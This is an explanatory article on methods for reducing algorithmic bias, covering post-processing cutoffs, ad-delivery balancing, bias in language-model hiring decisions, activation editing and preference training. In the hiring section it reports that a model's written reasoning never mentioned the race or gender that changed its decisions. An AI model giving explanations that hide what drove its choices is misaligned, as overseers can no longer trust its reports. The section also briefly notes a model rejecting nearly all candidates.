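A dataset can have equal numbers of men and women and still link sex to the outcome. In the experiments by Hall and colleagues, half the images were inverted at every value of ε, yet the models amplified bias whenever the combinations of inversion and class were moderately uneven. An employer who wants to remove the link has to balance the numbers of qualified men, unqualified men, qualified women and unqualified women.

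If the groups' true base rates differ, training a model on data in which half of each group qualifies produces scores that don't match the real probabilities, so the scores need recalibrating.

Balancing all the combinations also doesn't make them equally easy to learn. On the sentence task, Sagawa and colleagues drew training examples equally from every group and got 64.8% accuracy in the worst-served group, below the 66.4% from ordinary training. Group-robust training reached 77.7% because it adjusted the groups' weights in response to their errors. Hill and colleagues found that retraining on the same task worked best when the mix contained more of the majority, and did worse as the groups approached equal size.

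How a builder balances the data also matters. Discarding examples from larger groups wastes data, but repeating or reweighting examples from smaller ones can make training unstable. Hill and colleagues found that an ordinary network trained to recognise blond hair did very poorly on its worst-served group when they gave the rarer hair colour more weight. Retraining only the network's last layer on data balanced by hair colour made it perform as well on that group as the best ordinary network.

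Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the science of AI training, consider an image generator meant to show women in each profession at the rate found in US labour statistics. They conclude that matching the training data to that rate is not enough, and that no existing training method reliably produces the desired result. For now, developers have to train a model on each of several data mixes and measure what it produces.

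## Adjusting scores and decisions after training

A builder who can't retrain a model, perhaps because a vendor owns it, can still change its scores, cutoffs or rankings before anyone acts on them. Researchers call this post-processing.

### A separate cutoff for each group

Hardt and colleagues proposed setting a different cutoff for each group. Suppose a model scores job applicants from 0 to 100, and its scores are less accurate for women than for men. The table shows how many applicants score above each cutoff:

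| Cutoff | Qualified men | Unqualified men | Qualified women | Unqualified women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 60% | 5% | 20% | 5% |
| 70 | 70% | 10% | 35% | 10% |
| 60 | 80% | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| 50 | 90% | 40% | 80% | 40% |

With a single cutoff of 60, the employer selects 80% of qualified men and 60% of qualified women. Lowering the women's cutoff to 50 achieves equal opportunity, because the employer then selects 80% of the qualified people in each group. But it also selects 40% of unqualified women, compared with 20% of unqualified men.

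Equalized odds requires those two rates to match as well, and no pair of cutoffs in the table achieves this, so the employer has to make its decisions about men less accurate. For example, it can select every man who scores above 70 and a random third of the rest. That selects 70% + 1/3 × 30% = 80% of qualified men and 10% + 1/3 × 90% = 40% of unqualified men, the same as for women. In general, the method uses up to two cutoffs per group. It selects everyone above the higher cutoff, rejects everyone below the lower one, and selects at random from those in between.

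Hardt and colleagues estimated what each criterion would cost a lender, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. They assumed the lender makes money on borrowers with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. A single cutoff for everyone kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, but Black applicants who would have repaid were much less likely to qualify than white ones. Equal opportunity kept 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. The researchers chose a broad definition of default to make the differences easier to see, so these percentages don't apply directly to real lending.

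### Whether more elaborate methods do better

Post-processing looks crude, but Hardt and colleagues proved that it can't be beaten if the scores are the best possible estimates of each person's chances. With imperfect scores, the extra cost has a limit:

expected loss ≤ lowest possible loss + 2√2 × d

Here loss is the average cost of errors, and the lowest possible loss is that of the best rule that satisfies equalized odds. For each combination of group and true outcome, the share of people above a cutoff can differ between the actual scores and the best possible scores. The largest such difference, at any cutoff and for any combination, is d.

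Hundreds of later papers nevertheless reported improvements on post-processing. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) tested these claims. Hardt co-wrote the original method, so he had a stake in the result. The paper found two common flaws in earlier comparisons. Researchers often held post-processing to exact equality while allowing other methods a small gap. They also started from different models, so a method could score better just because its model made better predictions.

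Suppose model A is 80% accurate with a 20-point gap in error rates between groups, and model B, trained for fairness, is 77% accurate with a 5-point gap. Neither is clearly better, so Cruz and Hardt "unprocess" B by giving each group the cutoff that makes B most accurate, regardless of fairness. If B then reaches only 79%, A has the better scores, and A post-processed to a 5-point gap should be at least as accurate as the original B.

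They trained 1,000 models on each of five large datasets from a US census survey, covering 20 combinations of model type and fairness method. The tasks included predicting income and employment, and the data covered four racial groups. For each dataset, they picked the model that was most accurate after unprocessing and adjusted its cutoffs to reach every size of gap. That model was at least as accurate as the other 999 at every gap size, within statistical uncertainty. The result held in further tests, which brought the total to 11,000 models and 11 scenarios.

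Fairness training produced the most accurate scores on three of the five datasets. But one popular method took about ten times as long to train as an ordinary model, and part of its benefit may have come from the extra computing. All the data came in tables, where standard methods probably get close to the best possible scores. Results could differ for images and text.

Cruz and Hardt also provide a way to find the best cutoffs for any gap a builder will allow. Requiring exact equality can make random decisions necessary for every group except the one with the least accurate scores. In one of their examples, allowing a gap of five percentage points removed the need for randomness.

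### Austria's job-seeker model

Results from a small dataset are less favorable. In 2018, Austria's public employment service began piloting AMAS, a model that predicts whether a job seeker will soon find work. Young people with a predicted chance above 66% would get less support, so a false positive would mean less help for someone who needs it.

Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, rebuilt the AMAS model from its published coefficients. They used records of 678 job seekers under 25 in Vienna, keeping 30% for testing. In the test data, the share who found work was 9 percentage points higher among women than among men. The share predicted to succeed was 19 points higher among women under AMAS and 30 points higher under a new model trained on the Viennese data, so both models amplified the difference.

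| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Gap in positive predictions | Gap in true positive rate | Gap in false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMAS | 67% | 50% | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| AMAS, post-processed | 64% | 38% | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| New model | 69% | 55% | 30 | 40 | 23 |
| New model, reweighted data | 66% | 48% | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| New model, fairness constraint in training | 66% | 49% | 12 | 7 | 0 |
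| New model, post-processed | 65% | 45% | 3 | −1 | 3 |

The gaps are women's rates minus men's, in percentage points. Precision is the share of people predicted to find work who did.

Every method lowered accuracy by three to five points, so the paper's abstract is a little generous in saying that most of them improved fairness "without compromising performance". With about 200 people in the test set, though, three points is only about six people. Accuracy is also a weak measure here, because about two thirds of the job seekers didn't find work, and a model that predicted that nobody would find work would score about as well as AMAS.

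Post-processing AMAS raised the overall false positive rate, the share of people needing support who are wrongly denied it, from 7% to 11%. Together with the gaps in the table, this implies that the rate fell from about 19% to 13% among women but rose from almost zero to about 9% among men.

### Holding predictions to the training proportions

Zhao and colleagues designed a correction specifically for amplification. It adjusts a whole batch of predictions together. For each activity, men's share of the people the model labels with it must stay close to b\*, their share in the training data:

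b\* − 0.05 ≤ men labelled / (men labelled + women labelled) ≤ b\* + 0.05

The correction works as follows:

1. Give each image the labels that the model scores highest.
2. Calculate men's share of each activity across the batch.
3. If a share is outside its limits, add a penalty to the combination that appears too often, such as "woman cooking".
4. Subtract the penalties from the model's scores, relabel the images and repeat, up to 100 times.

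On new images, the adjustment reduced mean bias amplification by 40.5% for activities (from 0.042 to 0.025) and by 47.5% for objects (from 0.040 to 0.021), while the models' performance scores fell by less than 0.2 points. Performance fell so little partly because the adjustment first changes predictions for images where the model was nearly undecided.

The correction left much of the bias in place. In the cooking example described earlier, it raised men's share of the predictions only from 16% to 20%, well below their 33% share of the training images. The number of activities outside their limits fell from 149 to 102. The method was also less effective for activities that had little bias to begin with. Zhao and colleagues suspect that this bias comes from the images themselves, so an adjustment that ignores the images' content can't easily remove it.

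The correction doesn't need true labels for the new images, but it relies on those images being similar to the training images. Its target is the proportions in the training data, so it doesn't remove any bias in them.

### Re-ranking candidates on LinkedIn

LinkedIn uses post-processing in the tool that recruiters use to search for candidates. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes how the tool keeps each gender's share of a results list close to its share of all the candidates who match the search.

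The tool fills the list from the top. For the first k positions, each gender's minimum number of candidates is its target share times k, rounded down, and its maximum is the same number rounded up. If a gender is about to fall below its minimum, its highest-scoring remaining candidate gets the next place. Otherwise the place goes to the highest-scoring remaining candidate from any gender still below its maximum. If 40% of matching candidates are women but men have all the highest scores, the women in the top ten appear in positions 3, 5, 8 and 10.

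LinkedIn tested this for three weeks in 2018 on hundreds of thousands of recruiters, half of whom got the adjusted lists. The share of searches with representative results rose from 33% to 95%. In the top 100 results, the less well represented gender typically went from about 77% of its target share to about 99%. The total numbers of messages that recruiters sent and that candidates accepted didn't change significantly, but these totals don't show whether recruiters contacted or hired more women. LinkedIn extended the system to all recruiters.

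The engineers chose post-processing partly because other software changes the results after the model has scored them, for example by removing people who already work at the recruiter's company. A correction made at the end also covers any imbalance those steps introduce. But it can't correct the target itself, which will be too low if women with the right skills are less likely to list the keywords recruiters search for.

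### Balancing who sees an advertisement

Under a 2022 settlement with the Justice Department over discrimination in housing advertisements, Meta, which owns Facebook, built a system to balance who sees them. Advertisements compete in an auction for each user's attention. The system regularly compares an advertisement's audience with a target and raises or lowers its bids to bring the two closer. It measures the gap as:

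gap = ½ × Σ |target share − actual share|

The sum runs over the groups. A group's target is its share of all the advertisements that Meta recently showed to users the advertiser could have reached. If the target is 50% men and 50% women and the actual split is 40% men and 60% women, the gap is 10%. Among housing advertisements shown at least 1,000 times, 91.7% must have a gap of no more than 10% by gender, and 81.0% must meet the same limit by race. The Justice Department announced that court oversight would run through June 27, 2026.

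Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested Meta's system for reducing discrimination by buying 36 pairs of identical advertisements. They labelled one advertisement in each pair as housing, which switched the system on. In all 18 pairs used to measure race, the racial gap was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. Gender gaps were mostly small already. They couldn't see Meta's targets, so they estimated them from the average audience of the adjusted advertisements. This makes those advertisements look somewhat closer to the targets than they may have been.

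Along with this improvement, the adjusted advertisements reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the average cost of reaching each person rose by 12.02%. For a hair product that Meta's algorithm showed mainly to Black women, the system reached fewer people in both groups in four of six comparisons.

Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements, where it had much less effect. The hair advertisement's audience was 60–65% Black without the system, 43–44% Black when the advertisement was labelled as housing, and 55–60% Black when it was labelled as a job or credit advertisement. The effect may have been smaller because the settlement's targets did not cover jobs or credit.

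Imana and colleagues also split each $20 budget equally among four separate campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In most comparisons, this reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost per person. Much of the cost therefore came from how Meta chose to balance the audiences, although equal budgets don't guarantee equal audiences.

### What has to be in place

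Group-specific cutoffs require knowing each person's group when deciding. When people haven't stated their group, a builder can estimate it, as Meta does for race from surnames and postcodes. Some estimates will be wrong, so part of the adjustment will go to the wrong people.

Using group membership in this way must also be lawful. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 bans employers from adjusting scores or using different cutoffs on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. American employers therefore probably could not use the separate cutoffs in the hiring example. In Meta's system, the component that adjusts bids receives a summary of the viewer and the latest measured gap, so it does not use an individual's race or gender directly. Where the law forbids group-specific decisions, a builder can use methods such as group-robust training, which needs group labels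 only during training.

The labels used to set the cutoffs must also be accurate. If the records behind the earlier table of cutoffs counted a qualified woman as qualified only when she scored above 60, a cutoff of 60 would appear to select 100% of qualified women and only 80% of qualified men. To equalise these recorded rates, the employer would raise the women's cutoff until it selected 80% of the women recorded as qualified. This would increase the bias against women, because the share of truly qualified women selected would fall from 60% to 48%.

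### Equality that helps nobody

An employer could also achieve equal opportunity by leaving the women's cutoff at 60 and raising the men's to 75. It would then select 60% of qualified people in each group. This would exclude some qualified men without benefiting any woman, unless the employer gave the freed places to women.

Philosophers call this levelling down. A strict egalitarian, who judges justice only by equality, would rather everyone be equally badly off than have some people better off than others. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that research on fair algorithms has adopted this view by default and so causes avoidable harm. Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology, objects more broadly in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*. She says there are "a billion ways" to select equal numbers of men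 and women, and that many of them don't serve the reason for wanting equality.

The targets in Meta's settlement count how often an advertisement appears rather than how many people see it. Imana and colleagues point out that showing an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced. The targets also give small and large advertisements equal weight. In a sample of political advertisements, exempting the largest 19% would have left 78.9% of all views uncorrected. The targets would have allowed Meta to use either method, though there is no evidence that it did.

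Hardt and colleagues reply that, under their criteria, the decision-maker bears the losses from poor prediction and can reduce them by collecting better data. A lender that loses profit because its scores are unreliable for Black applicants has a reason to improve them. This incentive works only if the decision-maker bears the losses. In Hardt and colleagues' credit example, equalized odds made loans slightly harder to get for people in every group who would have repaid them. Meta's system passed the losses on to advertisers and users.

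Another reply is that levelling down may not always be wrong. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* cites the philosopher Campbell Brown, who asks critics of levelling down to explain what they mean when they say one situation is better than another "in a respect". Someone who thinks unequal treatment is bad in itself could accept some loss to reduce it. Such a loss is harder to defend when it is a missed diagnosis than when it is a slightly less convenient service.

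A builder can rule out levelling down when setting the target, by requiring that the disadvantaged group's true positive rate rise and that no group's rate fall below a stated minimum. Imana and colleagues similarly suggest requiring that Meta's system not reduce the total number of times an advertisement appears. When places are limited, as on the first page of a recruiter's search, some people must lose for others to gain, so the builder has to decide how large a loss is acceptable. Weerts argues that nobody can judge from numbers alone whether a difference between groups is justified, and the Dutch human rights institute that commissioned her work advises including a lawyer and an expert in the field alongside the data scientist.

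## Reducing bias in language models

Most of the safeguards described so far suit a model that makes one kind of decision. A language model learns to predict what comes next in a very large collection of text, and people then use the same model to score job applicants, write résumés and settle arguments. No single label describes what it should predict for all these uses, so its developer can't fix bias by choosing a better label. An employer that pays to use the model can't reweight the training data, because it has no access to them.

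Bias can also vary from one use to another. *AI judges men more harshly. Can you trust its relationship advice?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a benchmark of 1,298 conflict scenarios in which ten models, including GPT-5.4, judged men more harshly than women for the same misconduct. An employer that had tested a model only on scoring résumés would have no reason to expect this bias.

A language model reads whole documents, which have no "sex" column to delete, and it can infer a person's group from a name, a dialect, a college or a turn of phrase.

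Researchers usually test for bias by giving a model the same résumé twice and changing only the name or the stated sex. Any difference between the two answers must come from that change or from chance. But a model can pass this test and still select far fewer women than men, because women's real résumés differ from men's in other ways and the model may undervalue what women's résumés contain. The test therefore misses some of the disparities that demographic parity or equal opportunity measures.

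These tests don't all find bias in the same direction. *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (Rozado, 2025) asked 22 models to choose between two CVs for a given job description, one with a man's first name and one with a woman's, then swapped the names and asked again. All 22 models favoured the women. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* reports that leading models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men with identical qualifications. Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* also found that Black men fared especially badly in a simulation. A correction that only raises the average score of women, or of Black applicants as a whole, could leave Black men no better off.

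### Opposite gaps in different occupations

*Automating inequality?*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026, had language models write and judge résumés. According to Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, the six models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral and Meta, and included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4. They wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 American occupations, an average of 60 per model for each occupation. The researchers varied only the applicant's sex. The models then scored the applicants and suggested salaries.

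The models described women more often than men as friendly, helpful to colleagues and willing to take on extra duties, qualities that seldom lead to promotion. They could also score the same résumé differently when the researchers changed only the stated sex. A woman could therefore be at a disadvantage both when a model wrote her résumé and when a model scored it.

Women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where women hold less than 10% of the jobs, and higher by about the same amount where women hold more than 80%. The average gap across all occupations was close to zero, so an employer that checked only the average would have missed both gaps. Cruz, Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026), who tested automated CV screening on synthetic data, also conclude that fairness has to be assessed separately in each context.

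Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, says in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) that this cancelling out explains why earlier studies contradicted each other. It can't be the whole explanation, because Rozado's 22 models favoured women overall.

Small differences in scores matter most near a cutoff. In a simulated first round of screening, women in the most male-dominated occupations were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass.

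The models also suggested salaries for women that were 1.6% lower on average, or about $79 less on a monthly salary of $5,000. In occupations with especially large pay gaps, the difference could reach about $186. Women who follow such advice may ask for less. Carrasco Farré points out that the average difference is far below the real pay gap. By that comparison the models reduced the disparity, but the comparison favours them because the real gap also reflects differences in jobs and hours. Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026) reports that a Harvard and MIT study of 86,000 AI responses also found different salary advice for men and women.

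The experiment used artificial résumés in English and did not track real hiring, so it can't show how many people lose jobs this way.

### Instructions in the prompt

The easiest safeguard to apply is a sentence in the prompt telling the model to ignore race and gender. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tested this on short scenarios, written by a language model, about decisions such as hiring and lending. The study varied the person's race and gender by stating them or by changing the name. Bias fell sharply when the prompt stressed the importance of not letting demographic characteristics influence the decision.

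Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tried four such instructions, partly on real résumés, and got the same result. They then made the task more like real hiring by adding a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some versions they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. They kept the instructions against bias in the prompt throughout.

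| Task | Models | Gap in interview rates in favour of Black candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Little context | All those tested | Near zero |
| Meta's company details, yes-or-no answer | Mistral Small 24B | 11 points |
| Meta's company details, yes-or-no answer | GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 to 9 points |
| Meta's company details, reasoning before the answer | GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash | None measurable |
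| Meta's company details, reasoning, top 10% only | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash | The gap returned |

(Claude 3.5 Sonnet took over in the last row because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone.)

Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, although the gender gaps were generally smaller. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity on Meta's careers page caused the gap, but deleting it barely changed the gap. For some combinations of model, instruction and context, the gap reached 15 points. An employer therefore can't assume that an instruction that worked in one prompt will still work after the company description changes. It has to test the exact prompt it will use, including any limit on how many people the model may accept.

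Those models date from 2024 and 2025, but instructions helped little with the newer models in *Automating inequality?* either. Asking for gender neutrality changed almost nothing. Telling the models to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, according to Carrasco Farré, which was several times the gap it was meant to close. Antipov reports that this happened regardless of occupation, so it also applied to jobs where women already had the advantage. *JobFair* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) had already reported "overdebiasing" in older models. Carrasco Farré says that, in his experience, many companies rely on instructions like these.

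### Editing the model's internal representation of group

A model instructed to avoid bias still has everything it has inferred about an applicant. Karvonen and Marks tried to remove that information while the model was reading.

A language model converts each piece of text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which it updates through a series of layers. A person's race or gender often shifts these numbers in a consistent direction. The method finds the direction and cancels the shift:

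1. Give the model texts about people from two groups, such as men and women, and average the activations for each group at each layer. Call the averages r₊ and r₋.
2. Subtract one average from the other and divide each number by its usual spread. Rescale the result to length 1 to get the direction u.
3. Measure how far each average lies along u, and take the midpoint: b = ½(⟨r₊, u⟩ + ⟨r₋, u⟩).
4. While the model reads an application, move every activation v to the midpoint: v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u.

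Here ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along the direction u. Suppose texts about men average 2 along the gender direction and texts about women average 6, so the midpoint is 4. The edit moves an activation at 5.5 down by 1.5 and one at 2.5 up by 1.5, so both end at 4. It does the same for race, and leaves activations unchanged along directions unrelated to gender or race.

Karvonen and Marks found the directions using the artificial scenarios from Tamkin and colleagues, then tested the edit on real résumés. In settings where instructions had failed, the edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in all four open models they edited, and typically to below 1 point. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network. Without the edit, the models favoured applicants linked to Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked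 to Georgetown and Emory. College names also convey other information, such as prestige. But the edit reduced this gap using directions based only on race and gender, so at least part of the gap probably came from the models inferring race.

The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 percentage points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. In settings that had shown no bias, it changed the share of candidates accepted by at most 1.8 points. A simpler edit, which set each activation's position to zero instead of the midpoint, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

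This is the best-supported safeguard here for hiring decisions, but few employers can use it directly because it requires access to the model's activations, which companies don't have when they rent a model such as GPT-4o. They would need the developer to make the edit, or would have to run an open model themselves. Karvonen and Marks tested only Black and white candidates and only men and women, and their prompts typically had no detailed job description.

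The edit removes a difference along one direction for each trait, and a model may hold information about group in other forms. Karvonen and Marks also describe weaker results from a 2025 study by Nguyen and Tan, which used a different way of locating race. It roughly halved racial bias in two small models, but the reduction generalised poorly to new prompts. The edit also wouldn't help if a model undervalued experience in caring for others, whoever had it. Developers shouldn't apply the edit to every use of a general model, because some uses need information about group. For example, a model that gives medical advice may need a patient's sex to interpret a symptom.

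### Training on human preferences

Developers usually train a language model further after it has learned from text. In one common method, raters compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the reward model assumes that:

chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

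The developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting behaviour. If β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result is:

new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × e^(r/β)

A small β can greatly amplify a slight preference among raters. Suppose a model writes stories about engineers and starts with equal numbers of men and women. Raters see pairs of stories that differ only in the engineer's sex, and they prefer the man 60% of the time. The score difference is then ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With β = 1, the trained model writes about a man 60% of the time, which matches the raters. With β = 0.5 the share is 69%, and with β = 0.1 it is 98%. At these lower values, the model follows the preference more consistently than the raters do, as in the earlier example of nurses and doctors.

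*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the extreme case "preference collapse" and proposes replacing the usual penalty with a term that rewards variety. In the example, this would bring the share of men back to 60%, whatever the model did before. The correction prevents amplification but still copies the raters' own bias in full.

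The choice of raters matters for the same reason. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023) compared models' answers with American opinion polls. Models trained on human feedback had moved toward the views of liberal, educated and wealthier people. One model's answers showed more than 99% approval of Joe Biden, which is more agreement than any large group of people has. Those models are long out of date, but human feedback can shift newer models in the same way.

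Recruiting a wider range of raters may not be enough, because a single reward model still favours the majority's taste when groups disagree. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) instead learns a separate reward model for each group of raters and trains the language model to raise the lowest average reward among the groups. This is the same idea as the group-robust training described earlier. The tests used groups with different stylistic preferences, such as for short answers, so the method's effect on bias against protected groups remains uncertain.

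Training for fairness can also overshoot. *When Inclusion Turns Upside-Down* (Maier, 2026) describes seven experiments by Fulgu and Capraro on GPT models. The models tended to attribute phrases with masculine associations to female writers and judged violence against women as far less acceptable than comparable violence against men. Fulgu and Capraro suspect that training for inclusivity caused these results, but comparing finished models can't isolate its effect. The hiring study of 29 language models described earlier gives stronger evidence that later training can strengthen such preferences, because it compared models before and after that training.

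A developer can use the same kind of comparison as a safeguard by running paired résumé tests before and after preference training. If a gap appears only afterwards, the developer knows to look at the raters, the reward model or the strength of the penalty.

### Bias that open questions don't reveal

Later training has made models much less likely to express prejudice openly, but this can hide bias that still affects their decisions. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) gave models texts in African American English and in standard American English, without mentioning race, then had the models describe the speakers, match them with jobs and decide imaginary court cases.

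The models linked African American English with negative traits and less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical murder trials, they sentenced its speakers to death 27.7% of the time, compared with 22.8% for speakers of standard English. Yet when the prompt named Black people directly, the models trained on human feedback mostly described them positively. That training had reduced open prejudice more than covert prejudice.

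The newest model in the study was GPT-4, so these percentages are out of date. But the study showed that the usual tests can miss dialect bias. Karvonen and Marks found that models favoured candidates with names common among Black Americans, yet such a model might still mark down an applicant who writes in African American English. Employers whose models read cover letters or interview transcripts should test them with different dialects as well as different names.

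*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapted a psychological test of implicit bias for language models. Eight models matched each word in a list with one of two names or groups. Their matches followed common stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, even though they seldom endorsed these stereotypes when questioned directly. The associations were most closely related to decisions that compared two people. GPT-4, for example, was more likely to suggest people with typically white names as supervisors and people with other names for clerical work. A test that scores one applicant at a time could miss this bias, so a bias test should use the same format as the real decision.

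Reading a model's explanation is a poor substitute for such tests. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the candidate's apparent race or gender was changed. Its written reasoning never mentioned either trait. They found no mention in the other models' explanations either, even where the gaps between groups were statistically significant.

Bias can also be visible only when many texts are compared. Stanford (2025) reports that when ChatGPT wrote résumés for imaginary people, it made the women younger and less experienced than the men. Each résumé might look reasonable on its own, so a filter for offensive language would pass it. The researchers criticised companies for relying too much on simple filters.

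Language models can form stereotypes from experience as well as from training data. Sky TG24's *Quando l'AI discrimina nei colloqui di lavoro* (2026) describes a hiring simulation by researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago, in which models learned from experience about candidates from invented ethnic groups. The models ended up sorting the groups into different occupations more than people did. Because the groups were fictional, cleaning the training data could not have removed stereotypes about them. Long-running hiring agents that remember past candidates may need a separate test for stereotypes formed this way.

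### Removing names and other group markers

Hiding names works well when the name is the only difference between applicants. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and gave each label to men and women equally often, the models chose both sexes equally often. But several models preferred "Candidate A", so an employer that compares masked applicants should run each comparison twice, swapping the labels the second time. The Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* also concludes that masking can help, but recommends continuing to monitor outcomes for each group.

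The name may be the easiest clue to an applicant's sex to remove from a résumé, but other clues can remain. In *Automating inequality?*, the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to sex from résumés written by language models. A classifier could still identify the intended sex 81% of the time, compared with about 50% by guessing. As Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) points out, this figure applies only to the experiment's résumés and doesn't show how often an employer could identify a real applicant's sex. The prompts indicated the applicant's sex, so the models may have produced more stereotyped résumés than people would write for themselves.

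*When it comes to jobs, AI does not like parents*, an article by researchers in Pursuit, says it is "near-impossible to gender-blind a CV" because gender affects how people write, where they work and what they study. Peña, Fierrez and colleagues propose reducing the gender information a recruitment model receives during training, which could catch clues that a list of forbidden words would miss. Only whoever trains the model can do this.

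Masking is still worth doing because it takes little effort and removes the strongest clues. An employer using an open model can combine it with the internal edit, which reduced the effect of college names that masking had left in place. To check the result, the employer still needs a separate record of each applicant's group.

Applicants who use a model to write their résumés can reduce bias in the content by including detailed information about their education and experience in the prompt. In *Automating inequality?*, this made the content of men's and women's résumés more alike. The scoring remained biased, so a woman could still get a lower score than a man with the same résumé.

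## Designing how people use the system's advice

Many organisations rely on human reviewers to catch any bias that remains in a system's advice. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI in high-risk uses. In a survey that the University of Washington cites, 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review. This safeguard works only if reviewers can tell biased advice from good advice and are less biased than the system. Working with a biased system can make reviewers' own judgement worse.

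### How people absorbed a model's bias

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) describes a series of experiments with 1,401 people. In the main one, 50 people each looked at 100 sets of 12 faces, for half a second per set, and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half the sets were sadder, but the participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

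The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on those 5,000 answers. The network classified 65% of new sets of faces as "more sad". When they trained the same network on the correct answers instead, it was 96% accurate and almost unbiased.

As in the earlier example of nurses and doctors, the network amplified the bias because the right answer was unclear. Glickman and Sharot tested this with two more sets of labels, both with 53% marked "more sad". The network's bias stayed at three percentage points when the other labels were correct, but it labelled everything "more sad" when the labels were otherwise random. The human labels, which were 63% correct, fell between these extremes. More consistent labels would therefore have reduced the amplification even if they had been just as biased.

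Another 50 people did the task with the trained network. For each set, they answered, saw the network's answer and could then change theirs. When the network's answer differed from theirs, they switched 33% of the time. Their initial answers also shifted toward "more sad", even though they gave these before seeing the network's answer for that set. They had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time when working alone. With the network, they did so 50.7% of the time in the first of six blocks and 61.4% in the last.

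The researchers replaced the network with people to find out whether a human partner would have the same effect. Fifty participants studied the first group's answers and then judged new sets. They answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, which was not significantly different from the first group's rate. A final 50 people saw these answers as they worked, and their own first answers hardly changed.

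The network differed from the human partners in two ways, because its answers were more biased and participants knew they came from an AI. Two further groups of 50 separated these influences by working with mislabelled partners:

| Real source of the answers | What participants believed | Switched when the partner disagreed | Rise in "more sad" first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 33% | 6.4 points |
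| Network | Person | 17% | 3.9 points |
| People | AI | 32% | 2.5 points |
| People | Person | 11% | 0.9 points (not significant) |

Calling the partner an AI made people much more willing to switch to its answers, even when those answers came from other people. Both the label and the stronger bias contributed to the gradual change in people's first answers. An employer that presents a score as the work of an advanced AI may therefore give the score more influence without making it more accurate.

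Another experiment found a similar effect on a social judgement, which is closer to choosing job applicants than judging sad faces is. The image generator Stable Diffusion showed white men in 85% of its pictures of financial managers, although men of all races hold only 44% of these jobs in the US. Participants looked at six faces of different races and genders and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the white man 32% of the time before seeing the generated pictures and 38% afterwards. The share did not rise in a control group that saw abstract patterns instead. The researchers measured the change soon after people saw the pictures, so it may not last.

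### Advice that goes against a stereotype

Biased advice can also push people away from a stereotype they already hold. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) asked 782 people for their first impressions of strangers' faces. In the first two of four experiments, participants picked two traits out of six for each face. Earlier raters had scored how strongly each trait is associated with men or women, so the researchers could measure how closely the choices followed gender stereotypes. Participants judged 24 faces without advice, then 24 more with two traits highlighted as an AI's recommendations, which the researchers had actually chosen in advance.

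Participants stereotyped somewhat even without advice. Recommendations that always matched the stereotypes strengthened this tendency, while those that always contradicted them reversed it, so participants gave men the more "female" traits and women the more "male" ones.

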